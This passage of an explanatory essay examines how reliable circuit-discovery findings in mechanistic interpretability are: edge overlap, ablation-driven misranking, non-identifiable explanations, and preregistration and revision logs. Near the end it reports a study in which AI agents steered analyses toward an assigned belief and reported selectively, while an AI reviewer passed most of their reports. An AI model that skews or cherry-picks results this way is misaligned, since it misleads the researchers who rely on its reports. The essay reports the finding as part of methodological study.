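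The 4% overlap also reflects differences in circuit size. The published distribution of sizes implies that in 47% of all pairs, one circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the other. Such a pair cannot have a similarity above 0.04, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The 4% figure is correct, but it does not show that analysts who agreed on a size would find almost entirely different circuits.

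The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model but had not yet run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Whether different edges do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits often differ in their edges because different sets of edges can implement the same mechanism. In its main task, a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". The researchers tested five conditions, four using words from different frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and one mixed control. With ACDC, they extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, which gave the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

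Circuits from different bands looked different, with mean Jaccard similarities ranging from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.76 in the smallest. But circuits from three searches within the same band differed almost as much. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21 to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits, yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test prompts.

The researchers then isolated edges that ACDC had selected for only one band. If the edges selected only for rare words were specific to those words, adding them to the edges common to all conditions should mainly help on rare words. In Pythia 1.4B, adding single-band edges raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own band and 0.73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81 to 97% as large as the gain on the edges' own band. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, it was 94 to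 99% as large.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, separate ablations had confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In those models, circuits for the same rule had a similarity of 0.79, circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control makes the results on word frequency much more convincing, although it was much simpler than competing mechanisms in an ordinary language model would be.

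Circuits did not always transfer fully. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer words. The proposed explanation is that circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

#### Mahale's reply

If all the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* did the same thing, a high flip rate would mean only that one mechanism has many descriptions. Mahale therefore recorded which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of the examples, but circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when two circuits agree only as often as their accuracies imply and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit got right was almost no help in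 predicting which ones another would get right.

The same correction weakens one piece of evidence on the other side. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracies in those models ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79% of examples if each had an accuracy of 0.88 (0.88² + 0.12²), and on 92% if each had an accuracy of 0.96. The reported agreement is about what chance would produce. The transfer results are better evidence because they directly test whether edges from one condition help in another.

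But a kappa near zero does not prove that the mechanisms differ. Two circuits that each get 95% of prompts right, with unrelated errors, have a kappa near zero even though they agree on about 90% of prompts. They may share the main mechanism and fail on different prompts because each lacks different minor parts. Many of Mahale's circuits also barely did the task. A third of them had only 10 edges, and average accuracy at the low end was 0.51, close to guessing if the choice is between two names. Disagreement among these circuits doesn't show whether circuits that do the task well would also disagree.

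The low kappa values may also result from how agreement was measured. Different seeds sample different prompts, and the paper does not specify whether circuits from different seeds were scored on a common set. If they were not, most comparisons would pair unrelated prompts, and kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits did. If a common set was used, it is more surprising that kappa never exceeded 0.047, even among the largest, most accurate circuits.

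The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used one method and one threshold per model, and compared circuits that mostly performed well. Mahale varied nearly everything and kept circuits of very different quality. Differences in edges between circuits may be mostly harmless in the first study but reflect real differences in function in Mahale's. A more decisive experiment would take Mahale's specifications, keep only circuits of similar size that pass a faithfulness threshold, and test whether adding the edges unique to one circuit improves the others on the same prompts.

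### Which claims instability undermines

Low overlap across resamples is strong evidence against claiming that a particular set of edges is *the* circuit. If an edge appears in half the resamples, a researcher should not call it essential to the mechanism without further evidence. Reporting how often each edge appears would let readers see which parts of the explanation depend on the sample.

If a fixed list of edges achieves a faithfulness of 0.90 on a sealed test set, that score remains valid even if the next search would return a different list. The model may also have a consistent mechanism despite low overlap between the lists. In the Pythia models, 85 to 100% of the known copying mechanism lay in the edges common to all conditions. In this mechanism, previous token heads attend to the token just before, and induction heads use their output to match a repeated passage with its earlier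 copy and repeat what came next. An explanation based on what those heads do could stay the same even though the full list of edges changes.

When a model has redundant routes, publishing only the edges that every search finds can make the circuit much worse. In Pythia 1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions recovered 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while the edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it.

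High overlap can be misleading, because a search can make the same mistake every time. In the network where A and B each copy the input, ACDC might always test B first and delete it because A is enough. Every resample would then return the same circuit, with a Jaccard similarity of 1, but that circuit would miss half the mechanism.

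## What a high held-out score leaves undecided

Testing a circuit on held-out prompts does not remove errors caused by the scoring method. A circuit's score can be written as f + b + e, where f is its true value, b is error from the scoring method, such as from the choice of ablation, and e is luck with the prompts. New prompts change e but not b. In the earlier example, the best of 20 equally good circuits scored 0.856 on the selection prompts and averaged 0.80 on held-out prompts. If the 20 scores had differed because of b instead, with the same standard deviation of 0.03, the winner would have averaged 0.856 on the held-out prompts too.

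### Misranking and context distortion

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether such errors can put two circuits of the same size in the wrong order. They call a pair misranked if one circuit has the higher faithfulness score on validation prompts but the other does better on separate test prompts.

They used 14 tasks. Four have published circuits in ordinary language models: IOI, year completion (Greater-Than), Python documentation, and acronym prediction. The other ten come from *InterpBench* (2024), the benchmark of small transformers with known circuits. For each task, they drew 100 validation prompts and 100 different test prompts, then followed three steps.

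1. Ablate everything outside the circuit and measure the KL divergence from the full model's predictions on the validation prompts. A lower divergence means higher faithfulness.
2. On the test prompts, measure how often the circuit gives the full model's answer. (On Greater-Than, any later year counts as correct.) This step always uses resampling ablation, with values from three other prompts in turn.
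3. Check whether the two measurements put each pair of circuits in the same order.

Some of the circuits were published or known ones with anywhere from one component to 75% of the components replaced by components from outside the circuit. Others came from running EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which trains a mask over the edges) with 30 seeds each. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks for each ablation used to compute the faithfulness score.

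| Circuits compared | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited, Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited, acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

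With resampling, the behaviourally worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of discovered circuits. On Greater-Than, using zeros instead of resampled values raised misranking among edited circuits from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is about the rate expected from random ordering.

Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, which then compute under conditions that may never occur in the intact model. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. A circuit can therefore score well because the replacement signals happen to disturb it less, regardless of what it does in normal operation.

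### How much the misranking rates show

Many of the misranked circuits were almost equally good. Among discovered circuits scored with resampling, the misranked pairs had a median gap of 0.67 percentage points on the test prompts, or about two answers out of 300 (100 prompts with three sets of replacement values). Only 36 of the 959 pairs differed by five points or more. If exactly one of two circuits is right on 3% of prompts, the gap between them has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so another 100 test prompts could easily reverse a gap of 0.67. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap when counting misranked pairs, so their rates of 13.2% to 24.4% include some pairs whose order was due only to noise.

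This probably also explains why misranking under resampling was more common among discovered circuits than edited ones. The edited IOI circuits ranged from nearly intact (99% agreement on average) to badly damaged (48%), so most pairs of them are easy to rank.

A circuit can also do well on one measurement and badly on the other. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. Circuit A gives them 0.95 and 0.05, and circuit B gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Only A gives the same answer as the model, but its KL divergence is 0.69, compared with 0.007 for B. If this pattern held across prompts, Geng and colleagues would count the pair as misranked and call B the worse circuit, even though B reproduces the model's near-even split much better than A does. They acknowledge that the two measurements need not agree, and that a tiny change can flip an answer when the probabilities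 are close.

A more basic problem is that the test score used as the standard also depends on an ablation. Every test measurement uses resampling, so changing the validation ablation to zeros changes only one side of the comparison. Misranking would increase somewhat even if neither ablation came closer to the intact model. The jump on Greater-Than is far too large to be noise, since the misranked pairs differed by 25.5 points on average. It shows that the two ablations rank the circuits very differently, but not which ranking is right.

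In one of the models with known circuits, the known circuit gave the full model's answer 99.9% of the time under resampling. Under zero ablation, 129 of 180 edited circuits were less accurate than the known one but had better faithfulness scores. These included all 30 circuits in which Geng and colleagues had replaced 75% of the correct edges, which gave the model's answer only 11% of the time. Resampling misranked only two of the 180. The researchers know the correct circuit from how the model was built, so the failure of zero ablation doesn't depend on their choice of standard.

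Still, this does not make resampling the safe choice everywhere, since ACDC did better with zeros on compiled transformers.

### Restoring the missing signals

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits. In 53 pairs, search methods had found both circuits, and in the other 47, one was the published or known circuit. The circuits in each pair differed by at least half a percentage point, and the wrong one had the better KL score on both the validation and test prompts. Without changing either circuit, they put some of the intact model's signals back in place of the ablated ones. They tried up to 50 random sets of signals per pair, in five sizes, and counted a success if a set that corrected the order on the validation prompts also corrected it on the test prompts.

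This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals, typically 17 connections into a single component, was enough. The order of two circuits can evidently depend on a small part of what surrounds them.

But Geng and colleagues did not run a control in which they tried the same procedure on correctly ranked pairs. If 50 attempts could reverse most of those too, restoration would show that close rankings are fragile, and the 96 successes would be weak evidence about which ranking to trust. They acknowledge that a restored signal may also supply information that the circuit could not have computed. They present restoration as a diagnosis and leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its context.

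### Errors in the formula and in the average

The formula can introduce an error as well. Normalised faithfulness goes wrong when the model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the real one, because the number it divides by is then negative. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give an example from a multiple-choice question about marketing. The full model's margin for the correct option was 0.17 on the question and 0.39 on its corrupted version, while the circuit's margin was 0.09. Its faithfulness came to 1.32, which suggests that it outperformed the model, when in fact it did worse. (The published scores use unrounded margins.)

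They propose measuring only how far the circuit is from the model:

1 − |m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(corrupted)|

with negative results set to zero. The same circuit then gets 0.68. Scoring more questions would not have corrected the original figure.

An average can also hide a wrong explanation. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are each true half the time. They swapped activations between inputs to find where the network stores the final answer. One early location had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78.

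To find out why, they grouped inputs whose activations could be swapped successfully. In the main group, "P and Q" was always false, so the answer equaled R. Within that group, a feature that carried only R could therefore be mistaken for one that carried the whole answer.

The arithmetic fits. If the location stores R alone, a swap fails when R is false in the source input and the two inputs differ on "P and Q". That happens with probability 1/2 × 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.19, so the expected accuracy is 0.81. If P and Q were each true only 10% of the time, the explanation would still be wrong, but its expected accuracy would be 0.99 on any number of fresh inputs, and a researcher would have little reason to doubt it.

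### Many explanations of one network

Many different explanations can achieve a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network so small that they could check every possible circuit. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Eighty-five circuits reproduced XOR perfectly when run alone, with the rest of the network deleted. An explanation of a circuit assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a way that fitted its activations. On average, 536 such assignments fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

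Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms for computing XOR and searched the network for places that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so the search did not identify a single explanation. An explanation is called non-identifiable when different candidates all meet the standard for validity. XOR has only four inputs (plus slight random noise in this experiment), so a larger test set could not have ruled out any of the matches.

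The counts exaggerate the variety because they treat two circuits that differ by a single connection as separate. Running a circuit with the rest of the network deleted is also a weak test of what the intact network does. But the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they might have fewer alternative circuits than these networks, though nobody can check this by enumerating them.

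Méloux and colleagues discuss two kinds of reply. The pragmatic one is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps someone control it. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a wider pragmatic shift towards improving methods against measurable proxies instead of trying to explain behaviour through a model's internals.

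The pragmatic reply is a good one for an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour and can check that it has gone. It is less helpful for someone who will use the circuit in a new way, because two explanations can make the same predictions on every test so far but different predictions about an edit nobody has tried. Relying on this reply also means giving up the claim to have found *the* mechanism, and a paper that does so should state which predictions or uses it has tested.

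The other response is to set stricter criteria for an explanation. The obvious rule, choosing the smallest circuit, did not single one out in these experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. A stricter rule would require researchers to show why each excluded component doesn't matter. Researchers could also be asked for several kinds of evidence at once. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether any realistic set of criteria would narrow the candidates to one.

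### Evidence the search did not optimise

Mask training, as used in Edge Pruning, searches for edges that keep the KL divergence low when corrupted values replace those on every other edge. If a researcher then reports the KL divergence under the same replacement on new prompts, the result mostly confirms that the search worked. Any bias that helped the circuit during the search will also help it on the test.

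Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated a related danger in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, which is that an explanation's scores can improve when the explanation hasn't changed. They studied explanations that pick out the words in a text that account for a model's prediction. Two common scores test these explanations by deleting words. Sufficiency measures whether the chosen words alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction weakens without them. Hsia and colleagues greatly raised both scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary text. They exploited the difference between ordinary text and text with deleted words, which lets a model respond differently to each.

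Their result does not apply directly to circuit research, because they altered the model and circuit researchers do not. But a circuit search may also exploit the unusual states that ablation creates, as Haider and colleagues warned, without anyone intending it.

Changing the metric does little to correct a misleading score. In Geng and colleagues' data on discovered circuits in the four language-model tasks, the worse circuit scored better on all three metrics (KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference) in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. The three metrics came from the same ablated runs, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate tests.

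Changing the ablation method is better, but still limited. *Verdict Tier 4*, a Mechanistic Validity web page on grading evidence for circuits, classes agreement between mean and resampling ablation as closer to replication than to independent support, because both rest on the same assumptions about intervention. Its example of independent support is the set of IOI heads found by manual analysis, ACDC and EAP-IG. By the page's own standard, these methods are less independent than it suggests, since all three rely heavily on patching.

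#### Predicting the effect of an edit

A more demanding test is to predict the effect of editing the circuit while the rest of the model keeps running. According to the published account of IOI, the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. A researcher could run the prompt in which John gives the drink, but replace these heads' outputs with their outputs from the same sentence with Mary giving it. If this account is right, the model should shift from "Mary" towards "John". This prediction depends on the claim about what the heads do, and can't be derived from a list of 26 heads and a faithfulness of 87%.

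Edits are most informative where rival explanations predict different results. In the earlier network with two redundant copies of its input, for example, forcing one copy to 1 revealed the flaw in the circuit that contained only the other copy.

One successful prediction could be luck, particularly if it concerns only whether a number rises or falls. With 20 independent edits, guessing would get at least 15 directions right about 2% of the time. Guessing the size of each change as well would be harder. The researcher should also avoid edits that guided the search, because predicting their effects would be another test of the search objective.

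### Agreement across languages and models

A circuit that depends on a quirk of English sentences might fail in another language even if its faithfulness on English prompts is excellent. Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes this a condition for accepting a circuit. The researcher starts with a reference family, a set of prompts that differ in wording, script or language but keep the meaning that matters for the task. The circuit then has to meet three requirements:

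- Necessity: ablating it damages the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: patching its activations into another run transfers the behaviour.
- Invariance: these effects hold up across the whole family.

*Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, apparently an earlier version of the proposal, describes what holding up might mean. In every version of the prompt, the effects must be large enough and have the same direction, and the task score must depend on the circuit's internal states in the same way.

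Only invariance adds a new test, because necessity and sufficiency repeat the usual ablation and patching tests. It protects well against circuits that depend on English word order or a particular list of names, but less well against context distortion, since setting activations to zero may disturb a network in much the same way whatever the language of the prompt.

The rule could also reject a circuit that is correct for one language but doesn't work in another, since a model may use different mechanisms in different languages, just as it may for variants of an English task. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence of a shared circuit in English and Chinese models. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested three grammatical constructions in four models and found that mechanisms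 consistently transferred between languages, more strongly when the languages had similar structures. Since transfer comes in degrees, "large enough" needs a threshold, and setting it after seeing the results is another choice that can favour the circuit.

Finding the same feature in several languages is weaker evidence than showing that it has the same effect in each. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looks for features involved in translation, using a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activations into many small components. In Gemma 2, the search found between 42 and 83 features in each of four combinations of languages, and 22 features appeared in all four. The paper treats these 22 as candidates for causal tests, because a feature can recur without affecting the translation.

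The researcher also has to know what differs between the inputs being compared. English and Chinese differ in script as well as grammar, so a feature that disappears in Chinese might respond to the Latin alphabet rather than to grammar. Writing the same language in another script would separate the two explanations. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends first identifying the property that varies, and checking at the end whether the intervention has the predicted effect in each language.

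Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the "same circuit". Head 5 in layer 9 of one model has no natural counterpart in another, so comparing lists of edges usually doesn't work. Researchers can instead compare what the components do. According to *Mechanistic Validity*, induction heads are the best case so far, because evidence for them comes from attention patterns, weights, changes during training, searches across models, and ablation. Any of the first four could have contradicted the claim even if the ablation scores were good.

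## Registered predictions and revision records, for researchers and AI agents

Every correction for repeated attempts depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a paper claims that a circuit's faithfulness is above 0.80 and reports a score 2.5 standard errors above 0.80. If every circuit tried has a true faithfulness of exactly 0.80, a single attempt would score that high 0.6% of the time. The best of 20 independent attempts would score that high 12% of the time, and the best of 100 would do so 46% of the time. The same score can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the number of attempts, which papers rarely report.

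*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) discusses behavioural experiments on language models, where another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and where the prompts and models that researchers abandon do not appear in the resulting paper. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Circuit searches on small models cost about as little and involve at least as many choices.

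### Registering the final test

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. Psychologists adopted it after large replication projects failed to reproduce many published findings. In a 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant effects, but only 36% of the replications did. Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with registration reducing selective reporting, but researchers who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways.

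For a circuit, registration builds on the three-way split of the prompts. Once the researcher has chosen a circuit and frozen it along with its scoring method, the remaining steps could be:

1. Freeze the data split, the number of test prompts and the rules for excluding any of them.
2. Write down each prediction with a pass mark, such as "faithfulness of at least 0.85 on 1,000 prompts from five unseen templates".
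3. Name a falsifier, meaning a result that would make the researcher withdraw the explanation itself.
4. State when a prediction will be unscoreable, for instance if the full model fails the task on the test prompts.
5. Publish the document, then open the test data and run the scoring code once.
6. Report every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable.

A circuit that misses its pass mark may only lack a few edges, so the explanation could still be right. A falsifier tests the explanation more directly. For IOI, the researcher could use the edit to the S-Inhibition Heads described earlier. If the edit does not weaken the model's preference for "Mary", the published account of those heads is wrong, even if the circuit is highly faithful.

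### Sign errors in five models

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) registered predictions about a common mistake in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation and does the rest correctly. They studied five models on two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. They used 1,000 discovery cases to look for the layers that push the model towards the sign it writes, and for a direction in the activations that represents "minus". They reserved 2,253 other cases for testing.

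They recorded their plans in git, a system that stores dated versions of files, each called a commit. Every model had its own document with six predictions. Roughly, they predicted that:

- the wrong sign would take the lead in late layers (P1);
- the chosen layers would push towards the written sign (P2);
- the direction would separate minus from plus (P3);
- removing the signal would weaken errors (P4);
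- the signal would also affect correct answers (P5);
- subtracting the direction would flip wrong signs, while a random direction of the same size would not (P6).

For Phi-4, they predicted that the interventions in P4 to P6 would do almost nothing.

| Model | Confirmed | Near miss | Miss | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
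| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The push towards the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the network in 97% of Phi-4's determinant errors, the highest share of the five models. Yet subtracting the direction flipped only 4% of the wrongly written minus signs in the held-out determinant cases. Across all models and tasks, the flip rate ranged from 4% to 93% (13 of 14 cases). Knowing where a model makes a decision was therefore a poor guide to whether editing there would change it.

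The Gemma case shows how registration limits a researcher's options. According to the appendix, the registered test layers were 55 and 58, but layers 58 and 60 later looked better on the held-out data. Agarwal and colleagues say they kept to the registered layers and accepted four near misses. Without a registered plan, they could have reported only the better pair.

However, the main text uses layers 58 and 60 and describes them as fixed on discovery data, which contradicts the appendix. The result for Gemma's one confirmed prediction, on steering, has the same number of flips (18) as the run at layers 58 and 60, so that score may not come from the registered layers either. Readers can check the committed files for the answer, which is a good reason to publish them.

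The total of 23 out of 29 also gives every prediction equal weight, however easy it was to confirm. The prediction that Gemma could be steered required at least 5% of errors to flip, while the prediction that Phi-4 could not be steered required at most 10% to flip. A flip rate of 7% would therefore have confirmed either prediction. The actual rates were 27.3% and 4.1%, so the overlap did not affect either result, but the passing ranges for opposite claims should not overlap. Agarwal and colleagues added Llama's steering test after the freeze and labelled it exploratory. Without it, the total is 22 out of 28.

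### Rules that a model learns and loses

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models and watched them learn a rule and then lose it. For example, the next pronoun after "Sue cried because" should be "she". One model trained on web text reached 94% accuracy on such prompts, but its accuracy then fell to nearly zero, although its training data still contained evidence for the rule. Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions about when rules survive, what changes inside the model, and whether editing the training data can destroy or restore a rule.

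| Group of predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Which rules survive | 4 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Public models | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Theory of the survival threshold | 0 | 2 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Internal mechanism | 3 | 1 | 2 | Triggered |
| Restoring a rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | Triggered |
| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 | Not triggered |
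| Destroying a rule | 3 | 0 | 2 | Not triggered |
| Destroying a second rule | 3 | 2 | 0 | None |
| New kinds of sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 of 7 triggered |

The scoring is strict. One prediction missed by 0.008 and counts as a failure, since there is no category for near misses.

Li and Sreedhar counted a prediction as unscoreable when it failed a validity check they had set beforehand. In one experiment, they reversed part of the evidence for the pronoun rule, and the rule disappeared in all three runs, as predicted. But the edit also damaged unrelated abilities in two of the runs, so the prediction did not count. The check removed a success in this case, but a check invented after the results could just as easily remove a failure. Validity checks therefore have to be in the registered document, and unscoreable predictions need their own column.

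Some of the failures led to a main finding, that rules are hard to restore once destroyed. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that adding enough evidence back to the training data would restore the rule, but no dose did, which triggered a falsifier. One possible explanation was that much of the evidence arrived too late in training. They registered a dated amendment, then ran new tests that gave the full dose before the point where the rule usually collapsed. The rule did not recover properly in any of the three runs. If they had reported only their successes, readers would have learned that rules are easy to destroy but would have missed this finding.

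The other triggered falsifier is harder to interpret. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that an internal measure of preference for "she" over "he" would end up negative in every run on web text. It did not in one run that kept much of the rule. They gave up the universal claim but kept the rest of their explanation, partly because, in the two runs they could score, the measure crossed zero at about the time the behaviour collapsed. This is reasonable, but readers could dispute which claim the falsifier was meant to test. A registered document should state which claim must be abandoned if the falsifier triggers.

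Vague wording causes similar trouble. Two predictions for the second rule relied on the phrases "gate fails" and "within noise", which Li and Sreedhar defined only when scoring them, though before computing the verdicts. They were more careful in their main experiment on destroying and restoring a rule, where they wrote a second scoring program from the registered text alone and checked that it agreed with the first on invented data before either program read real results.

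### Exploratory work

One objection to registration is that interpretability is mostly exploration, and researchers can't register a discovery before they make it. Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Mover Heads because an ablation had an unexpected effect. A rule that allowed only planned experiments would have discouraged them from following this up.

Only the confirmatory step needs registration. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to label each analysis as testing a hypothesis or generating one, and to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. A circuit researcher can spend months on unplanned experiments, then write a short registration document before testing the final circuit on unused prompts.

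Registration can still lock in a mistake, as it did with Gemma's layers. When that happens, the researcher should report the registered result, add the corrected analysis as exploratory, and test the correction on new data. Registration also doesn't make a plan good. Mahale registered the plan for *Explanation Multiplicity*, and more than half of its specifications still produced no usable circuit.

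### What a timestamp can prove

A git timestamp is weak evidence that a plan was written before the results were known. By default, git takes the date from the user's own computer, and users can change it or rewrite the history. A third-party registry gives a more reliable date, but this shows only that the plan existed by then. Its writers might already have seen the data, or they might have registered several plans and published the one that worked.

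Agarwal and colleagues included the held-out cases in each freeze commit. This lets readers check that nobody swapped the cases later, but it also means the researchers had the data when they wrote the predictions. The main text says they fixed the criteria before any held-out data existed, while the appendix claims only that they had not yet measured anything on it. The files are consistent with the appendix's claim, but readers have to trust the researchers that no measurements came first.

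Li and Sreedhar go further by keeping a second set of trained models for a later replication. They say they have never evaluated these models, but readers must also take this on trust, since the models already exist.

Circuit researchers can often do better because a program can generate their prompts. They can publish the frozen circuit and the prompt generator, then seed the generator with a number nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of a public lottery on a date named in the document. The test prompts then cannot have existed when the researchers registered their predictions. For handwritten prompts, a colleague could keep the test set and release it only after registration.

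### The revision log

Registration covers the final test, while a revision log covers the attempts that led to it. The log has one line for each attempt, and the researcher adds the line at the time instead of reconstructing it for the paper. Each line gives the change and the reason for it, what the researcher had seen beforehand, which data the attempt used, and the result. Crashed and discarded runs stay in. A short, invented log for an IOI circuit might look like this:

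| Run | Change | Seen before the change | Times selection set opened | Times test set opened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First circuit, 500 edges | Discovery prompts only | 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | Added two heads | Run 1's score and 20 failed selection prompts | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | New corrupted prompts | Run 2's score | 2 | 0 | Crashed, no score |
| 4 | Fixed the bug in run 3 | Error message | 3 | 0 | 0.83 |
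| 5 | None; circuit frozen | All of the above | 3 | 1 | 0.80 |

The paper should report the 0.80, because the 0.83 is the best of three scores on a reused selection set. Run 3 gave no score to select, but it should stay in the log, because someone could easily dismiss a run with a bad score as "broken" and forget about it.

Correcting for repeated tests on the same holdout may require more than the number of runs, because the possible error also depends on how much each result revealed. The log therefore needs to record whether the researcher or agent saw only pass or fail, saw a score, or read individual prompts.

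Li and Sreedhar have some rules for the log worth copying. They rename the files from failed builds instead of deleting them. They also prohibit adding random seeds after reading a verdict, because otherwise they could keep adding runs until the average gave the result they wanted.

### Outside review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside review, citing two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Both had passed ordinary peer review without the conflict being resolved.

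Lan and colleagues propose that review continue after publication, on a shared platform for work that seldom becomes a paper, such as failed replications, negative results and small follow-up checks. The platform would also link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, so that if any of these turned out to be wrong, readers could see what else was in doubt. Under their guidelines, auditors would check that researchers tested random or complete samples instead of hand-picked examples, reported negative cases and ran their method on null baselines. But Lan and colleagues warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be poor.

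The platform is a proposal, and nobody has tested whether it would work. In their example, another research paper resolved the conflict, so the example supports independent checking more than any particular system for it. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind causal claims, provides an outside audit of ten interpretability papers, including those on the IOI circuit and ACDC. It publishes the reasons for its ratings and the passages they rely on. However, an auditor who has only the paper cannot count attempts that nobody recorded.

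### What agents do with many attempts

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested what happens when AI agents can analyse the same data many times. They gave agents datasets and disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to be rigorous, but also gave it a short statement of belief on one side of the question. Each agent ran 100 analyses in ten rounds and reported one. This took about 15 minutes per agent and cost about $1.68.

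The agents' conclusions followed their assigned beliefs. On the immigration question, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 finished reports, and in a sample of 40, a majority of human experts found no major error in 31. But the logs showed that the two sides got nearly the same results in the first round, then diverged as each agent chose what to try next, and diverged further when the agents picked which analysis to report. A reviewer who reads only the final write-up of a circuit could easily miss the same kind of selection.

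Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value, the probability that another analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by running many agents and logging their analyses. For the immigration data, 13.5% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution of agent results. If 6 of 200 agent-built circuits matched or beat a published faithfulness of 0.90, the m-value would be 0.03. For circuits, though, a low m-value could result from either lucky selection or a better search, and a fresh test would be needed to tell which.

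### Agents as circuit researchers

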